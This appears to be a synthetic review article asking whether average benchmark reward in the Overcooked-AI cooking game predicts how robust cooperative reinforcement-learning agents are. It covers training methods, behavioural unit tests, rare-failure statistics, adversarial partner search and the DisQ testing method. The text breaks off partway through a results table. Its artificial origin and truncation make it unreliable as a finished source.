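# Does higher benchmark reward predict robustness of cooperative AI agents?

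## The cooking game, the training methods and the scores

Cooperative AI agents are programs that work with a person or another program towards a shared goal. Most of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions in a simulated environment and shifts its behaviour towards those that earn more numerical reward. In the fully cooperative case, both partners receive the same reward. Researchers usually rank such agents by the average total reward the team earns per episode, which is one full run of the task.

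An agent that delivers more soups per episode than another in the same cooking game may or may not cope when somebody has left a plate on a counter or when its partner stops moving. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) raised both cases in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They used Overcooked-AI, a two-player kitchen simulation, and much of the later evidence comes from the same game.

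### The kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks stand on a small grid of tiles. At every timestep, each cook moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or "interacts" with the tile in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks carry three onions, one at a time, from a dispenser to a pot, where the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook then fetches a dish, puts the soup in it and carries it to the serving area, and both cooks receive 20 points.

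One soup takes nine interactions, counted as button presses: three to pick up onions, three to put them in the pot, and one each to take a dish, lift the soup and serve it. The rules don't assign these steps to particular cooks. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) specifies that a cook or a counter can hold only one item at a time. A cook with a surplus onion therefore has to put it somewhere before taking a dish.

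Carroll and colleagues ran each episode for 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups in that time. Strouse and colleagues used 540 timesteps when agents played with each other and 300 when they played with people, and they counted deliveries instead of points. Raw scores from different papers therefore often can't be compared.

The five original layouts ask different things of the pair:

- Cramped Room is one small room with a single pot, where the cooks easily bump into each other.
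- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate kitchen, one with its onions far from the pots and its serving area close, the other the reverse, so the pair does best by dividing the work.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works if both cooks walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise; if they choose differently, they block each other.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes in one cook's room and the pots and serving area in the other's, so neither can finish a soup alone.
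- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter, where one cook can make soup by walking all the way round but passing ingredients across the counter is faster.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that this set is limited because all five kitchens offer only onions and allow one fixed recipe, so a cook has little to guess about its partner except where the partner will go. The current release of the *Overcooked-AI* software allows up to three ingredients per pot. Knott and colleagues designed four more layouts. Bottleneck has a corridor that fits one cook at a time, Room is a large open space, Center Objects has a central shortcut that usually only one cook can use, and Center Pots makes the pots easy to reach but awkward to walk around.

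The original five layouts are still the standard. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first.

### From soups to a score

Formally, the kitchen is a two-player cooperative Markov game. It consists of a set of states (where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in the pots), a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the two actions, a reward that both players share, a distribution of starting states, and a time limit. A policy is the rule by which a player chooses its actions. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, an agent with policy $\pi_c$ and a partner with policy $\pi_p$ have the expected return

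$$S(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a^c_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at timestep $t$, $a^c_t$ and $a^p_t$ are the two players' actions, $R$ is the shared reward and $H$ is the time limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over starting states, any chance events in the game and random choices in the two policies. Researchers estimate this average rather than compute it exactly. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, used 100 episodes per agent and repeated the training with five random seeds, which set a network's initial values.

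The reward an agent learns from differs slightly from the score researchers report. An untrained agent acting at random will almost never complete a soup, so Carroll and colleagues gave small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced them to zero during training. Learning algorithms also discount later rewards. At the common setting of 0.99 per timestep, a soup delivered 100 timesteps from now counts for about 37% of its value. The reported score normally includes neither the extra rewards nor the discount.

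The formula includes two policies, so an agent's score depends on its partner as well as the layout. This is easy to forget when reading a ranking.

### How agents learn, and why self-play gets stuck

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. The method produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, which are zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why cooperation is different. In a zero-sum game, each copy earns reward by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both have to keep changing and the games keep producing new experience. A cooperative game may have several good solutions, and once the pair has found one, neither player gains by trying another alone, so they stop exploring.

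Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the simplest illustration in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. A pair trained by self-play might settle on the fourth lever. If one player then tries the seventh, the team earns 0, and training pushes that player back to the fourth. The pair now has a perfect score and a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both partners follow it. A separately trained pair may have settled on any of the ten levers, so if the two pairs swap partners, the chance of a match is one in ten.

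Hu and colleagues then change the reward for one lever to 0.9. Self-play maximises reward, so it leads to a policy that chooses one of the other nine. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can single out. If both choose it for that reason, they score 0.9, whereas picking at random among the other nine gives an average of about 0.11. The policy with the lower self-play score is therefore much better for playing with a stranger. In Overcooked, the direction in which players move around Coordination Ring is a similar convention.

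Carroll and colleagues explain why wrong expectations do more harm in cooperation than in competition. In their competitive example, the agent expects its opponent to play well and chooses a branch that would be worth 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent expects its partner to play well and chooses a branch that would be worth 8, but the partner errs and the team gets 1.

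Self-play may also narrow the range of situations an agent sees. Knott and colleagues hypothesise that once a policy finds a good way to earn reward, it has no incentive to explore other states, so it fails when a partner's unexpected behaviour leads to a state it hasn't seen. This problem is separate from conventions, since an agent could know every convention and still freeze when the counter is cluttered.

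One remedy is to train the agent with a partner that plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each layout. They described each moment by 64 features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and trained a network to predict the person's next action. This method is called behaviour cloning (BC), and the resulting simulated human is called a BC partner. It copies people tolerably well where it has data and less well elsewhere. It also kept getting stuck, so they made it take a random action whenever it had been in the same position for three timesteps.

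Carroll and colleagues then treated the BC partner as part of the kitchen, which made the problem a single-player one, and trained an agent to maximize reward alongside it, known in game theory as a best response. In most layouts, agents trained with a competent BC partner from the start learned to let it collect the reward alone. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the BC partner. They skipped the self-play phase in Forced Coordination, where an idle cook gets no reward.

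Knott and colleagues also hand-designed another kind of simulated human, the Theory of Mind (ToM) partner. At every timestep it lists the tasks still open, picks one and moves towards it. Its settings control how many tasks ahead it plans, whether it takes the other cook into account, how often it stands still and how often it acts at random. Because it plans from the current state instead of imitating recordings of people, it should behave sensibly even in states that don't appear in those recordings.

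A single simulated human is still a single partner, and people differ. Hence the third family of methods, training against a population. Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced, does this without human data, in two stages:

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately in self-play, from different random seeds, and save each agent at three points: before any learning, at about half its final reward, and at the end. This yields 96 partners.
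2. They freeze those partners and train a new agent, drawing a partner at random for each episode.

The different seeds supply different conventions, and the saved versions supply different levels of skill without extra training. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to do all the adjusting. It maximises the average of $S(\pi_c,\pi_p)$ over the population. Strouse and colleagues contrast this with population play, in which all members learn together through random pairings. They argue that the shared reward in population play encourages all members to play alike, and that the result is not so different from self-play.

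More recent methods do not fit neatly into these families. Jha and colleagues keep self-play but vary the kitchen, using a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> solvable layouts. Zhang and colleagues combine varied kitchens with a population of partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the policy as a program, test it in self-play and revise the code.

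### Four scores for one agent

After training, an agent's score depends on which partner it cooks with. The self-play score is the agent's score with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. This score is easy to obtain, and both cooks share whatever conventions they learned in training.

To measure cross-play, researchers run the same training method several times from different seeds and pair agents from separate runs. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per method and played 500 episodes for every pairing. The results fill a ten-by-ten grid, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. The self-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Chirra and colleagues consider good cross-play necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. That seems right, because agents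 trained with one method may share habits that no outsider has.

Validation reward is the agent's score with simulated partners held out from training. Knott and colleagues used ten BC partners, trained on human games that the agent's own training partners had not learned from, and ten ToM partners with settings chosen by hand. Strouse and colleagues used three held-out groups: a BC partner, 60 self-play agents of varying design and skill, and agents that had learned nothing. The weakness of all such sets is that somebody has to choose them. Chirra and colleagues object that a set of partners can be diverse and new to the agent without resembling anyone it will meet in the real world.

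Testing agents with people avoids that objection but introduces other problems. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114, had each of them play with agents from every training method, and asked which partners they preferred. People learn during a game, so their scores partly measure how well they work around the agent's habits. Carroll and colleagues also noticed many games in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would break. They left these games out of their main averages but also published the figures with them included. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring ordinary teamwork, but these games came closest to testing how the agents behave in odd situations.

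### Robust to what?

"Robust" can mean several things for a cooperative agent, and what a score could predict depends on which meaning is used. Knott and colleagues separate two of them by asking whether the correct action would change if the agent had a different partner. If it would stay the same, the situation calls for state robustness, which is sensible behaviour in unusual situations. For example, an agent that needs a dish should pick up the one on the counter no matter who left it there.

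If the correct action depends on the partner, the situation calls for agent robustness. For example, the agent has to step aside for a stubborn cook who insists on delivering the soup in its hands and will not go round. Some of these cases also require memory, because at any single moment a cook who has left the keyboard looks just like one who is about to move. The agent can tell only from the preceding timesteps that it should take over the absent cook's tasks. Knott and colleagues check for both kinds of robustness with behavioural unit tests, which are fixed situations with one clearly correct response.

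*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes perturbation robustness from resilience. Perturbation robustness is the score a team earns while something interferes with its observations, its actions or the environment. The paper's example is a city's power grid, which should keep running despite noisy sensor readings and fluctuating demand. Resilience is the score a team earns from a disturbed state once the disturbance has stopped, as when the grid has to return to normal operation after an earthquake has caused a blackout.

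Resilience looks much like state robustness, since in both the agent starts somewhere unusual, but resilience is still a sum of rewards, while a unit test checks for one specific response. An agent that ignores the dish on the counter and walks to the dispenser for another fails the test, but may lose only a few timesteps of reward.

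## What an average score measures and what it leaves out

How much a mistake lowers the average score depends on how often it happens and how much reward the agent loses each time. Most evaluation episodes may contain no stray dish for the agent to ignore.

To separate cost from frequency, sort the evaluation episodes by partner $p$ and situation $x$, where $x$ is the most unusual thing that happened, such as "cluttered counter", "partner stopped moving" or "nothing unusual". Each episode belongs to exactly one pair, so the score is

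$$S=\sum_{p}\sum_{x}w(p,x)\,v(p,x)$$

Here $w(p,x)$ is the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent has partner $p$ and meets situation $x$, and $v(p,x)$ is the average reward in those episodes. The weights add up to 1. If an episode can earn between 0 and $M$ points, improving how the agent handles situation $x$ with partner $p$ from worst to best raises the score by at most $w(p,x)\times M$. If the weight is zero, the agent's behavior in that situation has no effect on the score.

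Researchers partly determine the weights in an average score by choosing the partners. Knott and colleagues' validation reward averages over 20 simulated partners, so every other kind of partner has zero weight. The weights also depend on how the agent and its partner play together. If a self-play pair never leaves plates lying around, its self-play score will be the same whether or not it could cope with a cluttered counter.

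Some situations that arise easily with a person are almost impossible with a simulated partner because of how it works. A person who leaves the keyboard, for example, can easily leave their character standing still for 50 timesteps. The Theory of Mind partner has a fixed chance of pausing at each timestep, about 0.6 on average across layouts. At that setting, pauses alone produce a standstill that long in about one in a billion 400-timestep episodes. At 0.8, near the top of the range the researchers used, they do so in about one in 1,000.

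### One failure in a thousand episodes

Suppose an agent normally earns 200 points per episode, but in 1 of 1,000 episodes its partner stands still for a long time, and the agent then freezes too and earns nothing. Its true mean is 0.999 × 200 = 199.8, only 0.2 below that of an agent that never freezes. A soup is worth 20 points, so one extra soup per hundred episodes would raise the mean by as much as fixing the failure. A training change that added a soup every fifty episodes but doubled the failure rate would still raise the average score.

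In practice, researchers see only an estimate of the mean. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes on average has about a 90% chance (0.999<sup>100</sup>) of never appearing in 100 evaluation episodes, in which case it has no effect on the reported score. If it appears once, it lowers the reported mean by 2 points. That drop is easy to mistake for noise, since the standard error over 100 episodes is also 2 points if episode scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, or one soup. Researchers would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

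A larger penalty doesn't solve this. If the failure subtracted 200,000 points, the true mean would fall to zero, but 90% of 100-episode tests would still contain no failure and give a score of 200.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that one needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of catching one fall would have required more than 300,000 episodes of random testing, more than training had used. Random testing found no falls in 36 of the 50 versions of the agent saved during training, so it could not rank those 36. A search guided by the falls of earlier, weaker versions found a fall in a median of 33 episodes. These agents acted alone, but the same calculation applies to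 a team.

Evaluation with people is even harder to scale up. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness that way and found that differences between players hid any signal unless the sample was very large.

Failures too rare to show up in an evaluation can still happen many times in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that is likely to misbehave on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would most likely miss the problem, but users sending ten billion prompts would encounter it about a hundred times.

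One response is to measure how close each test input comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the nearest misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But Schwarzer and Niekum found that the same method underestimated the risk from real user prompts marked as toxic for all eleven language models they tested. They also show that it can fail badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, because near misses on common inputs may reveal nothing about the rare ones. Similarly, how an agent plays with a moving partner may reveal little about how it plays with a motionless one.

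### Partners who adapt to the agent

So far the weights have been fixed, but in use they depend on the agent. A person who discovers that the agent can make soup alone may stop helping. If long standstills then occur in 5% of episodes instead of 0.1%, the failure in the example lowers the average score by 10 points instead of 0.2, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Research on "performative prediction" studies how deploying a model changes the data it then meets. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of that data when the model has parameters $\theta$. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the case where the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the transitions between states. Retraining on the new data changes the policy, which changes the data again. The paper shows that repeated retraining with a suitable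 regularising term converges if the environment responds smoothly to the policy. A partner who abruptly stops working with the agent would not meet that condition.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "train-test-deploy gap" to mean the difference between a system's performance on past data and its performance among actors who respond to it. A benchmark doesn't include those responses. They also argue that the more a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other actors make those patterns obsolete. This seems most convincing in their competitive examples, such as rival booking systems that fill restaurants with phantom reservations. In Overcooked, both cooks share the reward, so a partner has no reason to defeat the agent, and people may learn to steer it away from situations where it gets stuck. An evaluation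 score can therefore be too low or too high as a prediction of how the agent will perform once people adapt to it.

### Two meanings of "predict"

"Higher reward predicts robustness" can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean a correlation across agents, where those with higher scores also tend to be more robust. It can also mean agreement in direction, where a training change that raises the score also raises robustness.

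Suppose five hypothetical agents score 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 and pass 30%, 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of a set of behavioural tests. Retraining each one with a new method lowers its score by 5 points and raises its pass rate by 10 percentage points. Across all ten agents, original and retrained, the correlation between score and pass rate is still about 0.88, even though the method moved the two measures in opposite directions, because the differences in general skill are much larger than the method's effect. Anyone who picks the highest scorer gets the agent with 180 points and a 62% pass rate instead of the one with 175 points and a 72% pass rate.

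For the reverse case, suppose an agent trained with one method scores 200 and passes 30% of the tests, and an agent trained with another scores 120 and passes 60%. Adding more training partners raises both scores by 10 points and both pass rates by 5 percentage points. Score and robustness rise together within each method, but their correlation across all four agents is about −0.96.

Much of the evidence for a correlation across models comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers. Among the 78 trained in the standard way, accuracy on the usual test images predicted accuracy on a newly collected set almost perfectly. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation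 negative.

The two meanings suit different decisions. Someone choosing among finished agents needs reward and robustness to be correlated among the few top candidates, rather than across the whole range from poor to excellent. Someone deciding how to train the next agent needs changes in training to move reward and robustness in the same direction. In Overcooked, Knott and colleagues found that some training changes did this and others did not.

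### Points or share retained

Whether higher reward predicts robustness can depend on how robustness is measured, even with the same agents and the same disturbance. Suppose agent A scores 200 normally and 120 under disturbance, while agent B scores 150 and 110. A still has the higher score under disturbance, but it loses 80 points while B loses 40.

| | Normal score | Score when disturbed | Points lost | Share retained |
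|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Agent B | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73% |

A is more robust when measured in points, but B is more robust when measured by the share of its score it retains. Researchers use both measures. Li and colleagues measure perturbation robustness in points. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1.

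Robustness in points tends to correlate with the score because it contains the score. Write $D=S-L$, where $D$ is the disturbed score and $L$ the loss. If the loss is unrelated to the normal score, the correlation between $S$ and $D$ is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of the score and the loss across agents. With $\sigma_S=30$ and $\sigma_L=15$, the correlation is about 0.89, although a better score gives no protection whatever against the disturbance. If a harsher disturbance makes losses vary more, so that $\sigma_L=60$, it drops to about 0.45. The correlations that Li and colleagues measured also weaken as disturbances become more severe, and this arithmetic could account for part of that.

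The share of reward retained has the opposite weakness. An agent that earns only 20 points with or without a disturbance retains 100% of its reward, even though it performs poorly. The share also requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero. To combine tasks with different reward scales, Li and colleagues express each reward as a number of standard deviations above or below the task's mean. Zero then marks the task's mean rather than no reward, so percentages of these values are meaningless.

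Taori and colleagues propose comparing each model's performance under disturbance with the performance predicted from its normal score. They fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models and define "effective robustness" as $D-\beta(S)$, in the notation used here. If ordinary agents retain 65% of their score when disturbed, A should earn 130 but earns 120, and B should earn 97.5 but earns 110, so their effective robustness is $-10$ and $12.5$. Fitting the curve takes many ordinary agents, so a study that compares only four or five training methods can't do it reliably.

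Effective robustness isn't enough on its own either, since a training change can raise it while making the model less accurate everywhere. Taori and colleagues found something close to this in a test that used the hardest of several neighbouring video frames. Models trained on deliberately misleading images did 6.7 percentage points better than expected from their normal accuracy. But among models built on one common network design, this training lowered accuracy on the hard frames by an average of 8.5 points. The researchers therefore also want accuracy under the shift to improve.

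A is the better choice for a kitchen with constant disturbances because it delivers more soup, but B is more interesting to a researcher who wants to know which training method protects against disturbance.

### The case for the score

Average reward still has advantages. It is easy to compute, since a program can run thousands of episodes and add up the points. Once researchers have fixed the reward, the partners and the layouts, it is also objective, because nobody has to judge what the agent should have done. Knott and colleagues, by contrast, had to discard test situations in which the correct action was ambiguous. Average reward also includes failures that no test designer thought of, if they happen often enough.

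The score is most sensitive to general competence, which robustness also requires. An agent that can't navigate around a pot will struggle with any partner, ordinary or strange. When Knott and colleagues saw reward and test results move together, they suggested that the training change had affected the agent's general ability.

Rabanser and colleagues found some support for this outside cooking games. They tested 15 language models, released over about two years, as agents for customer service and general assistance. Robustness generally improved with model size, but overall reliability, which also covers consistency and the ability to anticipate failure, rose much less than accuracy. These agents worked alone, so the result is only indirect evidence about teams, but it fits the idea that competence helps robustness without guaranteeing it. On that view, a low score with a wide range of competent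 partners is good evidence that an agent isn't robust, while a high score is weaker evidence that it is.

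## How behavioural tests for cooperative agents are built

An evaluator who suspects that an agent freezes beside a motionless partner can start the game at the point where the partner stops, instead of waiting for the one episode in 1,000 in which that happens. Knott and colleagues took this idea from software engineering. A faulty program often gives the right output for almost every input, so programmers write unit tests, each of which runs the program on an awkward input and checks for the expected output. For a cooperative agent, an awkward input is an unusual kitchen or partner, and the expected output is sensible behaviour.

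### From an odd situation to a test

Knott and colleagues began by listing states that an agent might rarely meet in training, such as a finished soup that nobody has delivered, counters full of objects, or an agent holding something useless. They also listed kinds of partner: an expert, a beginner, one who likes to deliver the soups, and one who has stopped playing for a while.

A description like "counters full of objects" is too vague to score, so the researchers turned each entry into one or two exact positions where the right response would be obvious to a person with time to think. Each test consists of such a position, the response that counts as success, and a time limit.

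They then made several versions of every position by shifting the counter objects, the agent and the partner. A trained network may handle an onion on one counter but fail when the onion is on the next, so the result from a single version could depend on where things happened to be placed. Programmers seldom test for this because ordinary code that works in one case will normally work in the other.

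To find situations they hadn't thought of, the researchers trained agents, watched them play and joined in, steering the game into unusual states and behaving in ways few people would. They turned what they noticed into further tests.

They developed this procedure on the original Overcooked layouts. To avoid a procedure that worked only on those layouts, they wrote a new suite of ten types of test for the four layouts they had designed.

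| Category | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State robustness | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State robustness | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| State robustness | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on playing |
| State robustness | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Carry on playing |
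| Agent robustness | The partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent robustness | Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object on a counter |
| Agent robustness | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

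One test checks whether the agent will fetch a needed object from a counter. A pot is short of an onion, there are onions on the counters, the partner is already carrying a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion. The agent passes if it picks one up and puts it in the pot in time. The partner's style of play makes no difference because the partner's hands are full. If they were empty, the test would not work, because the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on which job the partner prefers.

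The blocked-path test pairs the agent with a cook that will not go around it, so the agent can pass the test only by moving aside. If the cook would go around, the agent might also pass by standing still for a moment.

When the partner has stopped moving, the right response also depends on how long the partner has been still. If a soup is ready, it may be reasonable at first to leave it to the partner, but after a number of timesteps without movement the agent should collect and deliver it itself. Knott and colleagues gave all their agents recurrent networks, which carry information from one timestep to the next, so the agents could in principle learn to notice how long the partner had been still.

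### Scoring the tests and checking them

The researchers score an agent by running 50 rollouts, which are short stretches of play from the test positions, and taking the average proportion of successes. If an agent's true pass rate is 50%, the standard error over 50 independent rollouts is about 7 percentage points. Averaging over several tests, layouts and training seeds reduces this error.

Because the rollouts start in the test positions, the test score does not reflect how often a situation comes up. It also does not reflect how much reward a mistake loses. The designers determine the weight of each situation by choosing what to include.

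To check that their tests measure sensible behaviour, Knott and colleagues ran them on their Theory of Mind (ToM) partner, the hand-designed planner, set to be as capable as possible. They expected it to do well on state robustness and agent robustness but not on agent robustness with memory, since it keeps no record of what its partner has done. It scored 86%, 95% and 75% respectively. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

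The 86% and 95% are reassuring because they mean that an agent built on explicit planning can pass most of these tests. The 75% pass rate is harder to interpret, because those tests were supposed to need memory and the planner has none, apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it has been stuck for a while. A plausible explanation for the passes is that an agent which always does the most urgent job itself will take over from a motionless partner without detecting that the partner has stopped. If so, a pass in this category is only weak evidence that an agent keeps track of its partner.

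The check is also somewhat circular because the same team designed the planner and the tests, and the planner chooses among tasks like "deliver the soup", which are very close to what the tests reward. Some of the tests came from probing trained networks for weaknesses, which further favours a planner.

A comparison between two simulated humans is more informative for the question of reward. Knott and colleagues also tested the ToM partner with settings fitted to human play, and the best behaviour cloning (BC) partner for each layout. Their average validation scores were close, 77.7 for the ToM partner and 71.8 for the BC partner, a difference of less than a third of a soup. Their test scores were far apart:

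| Simulated human | State robustness | Agent robustness | Agent robustness with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted ToM partner | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Best BC partner | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The comparison between these two players again favours a planner, but it shows that the tests can separate players with nearly equal rewards.

Later researchers have built on the idea of testing one ability at a time. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) extends Overcooked to 22 layouts and tests language-model agents in three modules. These assess whether an agent recognises when to change its plan and whether it then does so sensibly.

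### Why an adversary makes a poor tester

Writing tests by hand is slow, and an alternative is to have a program look for failures. In competitive games, researchers train an adversary, a player whose only aim is to reduce the agent's reward, and study how it wins. Knott and colleagues rejected unrestricted adversaries, both as testers and as training partners, because an adversary in a cooperative kitchen can stand at the serving area and stop anyone from delivering soup. The team then scores zero, however good the other cook is.

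In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained by seven methods against such an adversary. In their game, two players earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour, and neither can see where the other is. The adversary collected no coins, so all seven agents scored zero. Because every agent got the same score, the test can't rank them or show what to fix in their training.

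Their remedy is to require that the adversary be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one possible partner. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, they paired such an adversary with a self-play agent that scored 240 with its usual partner, and the score fell to 4.6. The agent expected the two cooks to pass each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, which would be sensible with a partner who did the same. The failure reveals a particular convention that the agent should learn not to rely on.

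Even a test with a rational adversary can miss a weakness. In the coin game, one version of the adversary lowered a self-play agent's reward only from 0.98 to 0.96, so the agent would have looked robust if that had been the only test. Another version, which searched for partners that a different agent could play well with but this one could not, lowered the reward to 0.16.

That more successful attack relies on regret. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define the cooperative regret of an agent $\pi_c$ with a partner $\pi_p$ as the reward the team misses because the agent isn't the partner's ideal teammate. In the notation used earlier, and with $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)$ for the best response to that partner, it is

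$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_c,\pi_p)=S(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p),\pi_p)-S(\pi_c,\pi_p)$$

If a cook always blocks the serving area, even an ideal teammate would score nothing, so regret is zero and a search for high regret would not favour that cook.

The rationality requirement of Lauffer and colleagues still allows a partner that cooperates perfectly with its ideal teammate but becomes useless as soon as anybody else does something different. Wang and colleagues point out that the requirement doesn't constrain a partner's behaviour in states that its ideal teammate never visits. They give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that makes a safety stop for the rest of the episode if its teammate comes too close. An ideal teammate keeps its distance and never triggers the stop. Any other teammate may trigger it, and after that no teammate could finish a dish. Wang and colleagues therefore favour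 partners with whom somebody could still do well from the states that actually arise in play.

Such restrictions make a search fairer but also narrower. A search for competent, rational partners is unlikely to produce one who wanders off in the middle of a game, which Knott and colleagues deliberately test for.

### Searching for difficult starting states

An adversary that can only rearrange the kitchen is easier to limit. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, allow at most three changes before an Overcooked game starts. Each change puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter within reach, or puts onions in an empty pot, so ordinary play could lead to the same state. Their program estimates how much each change would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions and combines the changes with the largest estimated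 effects.

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents with extra training averaged 341.8 points over 800 timesteps in the normal kitchen. They averaged 88.4 with randomly chosen changes to the kitchen and 36.8 with changes found by search. The random changes were enough to cause most of the loss, which suggests that test designers can find this kind of failure without much ingenuity. But Wang and Liu measured reward, not whether the agent responded correctly.

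In robotics, *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) describes a search for varied failures in shared workspaces, using a model that predicts each scenario's outcome. In one failure, the robot arm moved wrongly because it worked out too late which object the person wanted. The researchers recreated four scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated human's movements, to show that the failures weren't artefacts of the simulation.

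### Disagreement between agents as a warning sign

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) choose starting states using the agents' own estimates of future reward. Their method, DisQ (short for "Disagreeing Q-values"), applies to agents trained by Q-learning. For each available action, such an agent estimates the future reward from taking that action and then choosing the highest-rated action at every later step. This estimate is the action's Q-value.

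Agents trained on a shared reward should estimate roughly the same total reward from the same state. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and its teammate's is 20, at least one must be far off, so the two agents may be about to act on incompatible estimates.

Formally, let $o_i$ be what agent $i$ observes in state $s$, and let $Q_i^{\max}(s)=\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)$ be its highest Q-value there. The disagreement in that state is the sum of the differences over all pairs of agents:

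$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\left|Q_i^{\max}(s)-Q_j^{\max}(s)\right|$$

The state has a Q-value gap if $D(s)$ is greater than a threshold $\lambda$. Testing then goes as follows:

1. Run the agents from 25 ordinary starting states and set $\lambda$ at the 90th percentile of the disagreements at the start, so that roughly one start in ten exceeds it.
2. Generate a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the starting positions that have led to the lowest rewards.
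3. Compute all agents' Q-values for that state. This takes one calculation per agent and no play.
4. If there is a gap, play the episode and record the reward. If not, discard the state and generate another.

Gross and colleagues ran their behavioural tests in four environments. In Simple Spread, between two and six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can talk but not move, and its partner has to find the right landmark. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins against the clock, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights off zombies while a wizard heals the knight. For each task, counting each Simple Spread team size separately, they trained one team with a shared network and another with a separate network for each agent, which gave 16 configurations.

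They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was at or below the 5th percentile of the rewards the same agents earned in random testing. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5% by construction. The failure rates in five of the configurations show how much the results vary:

| Task and training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
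| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
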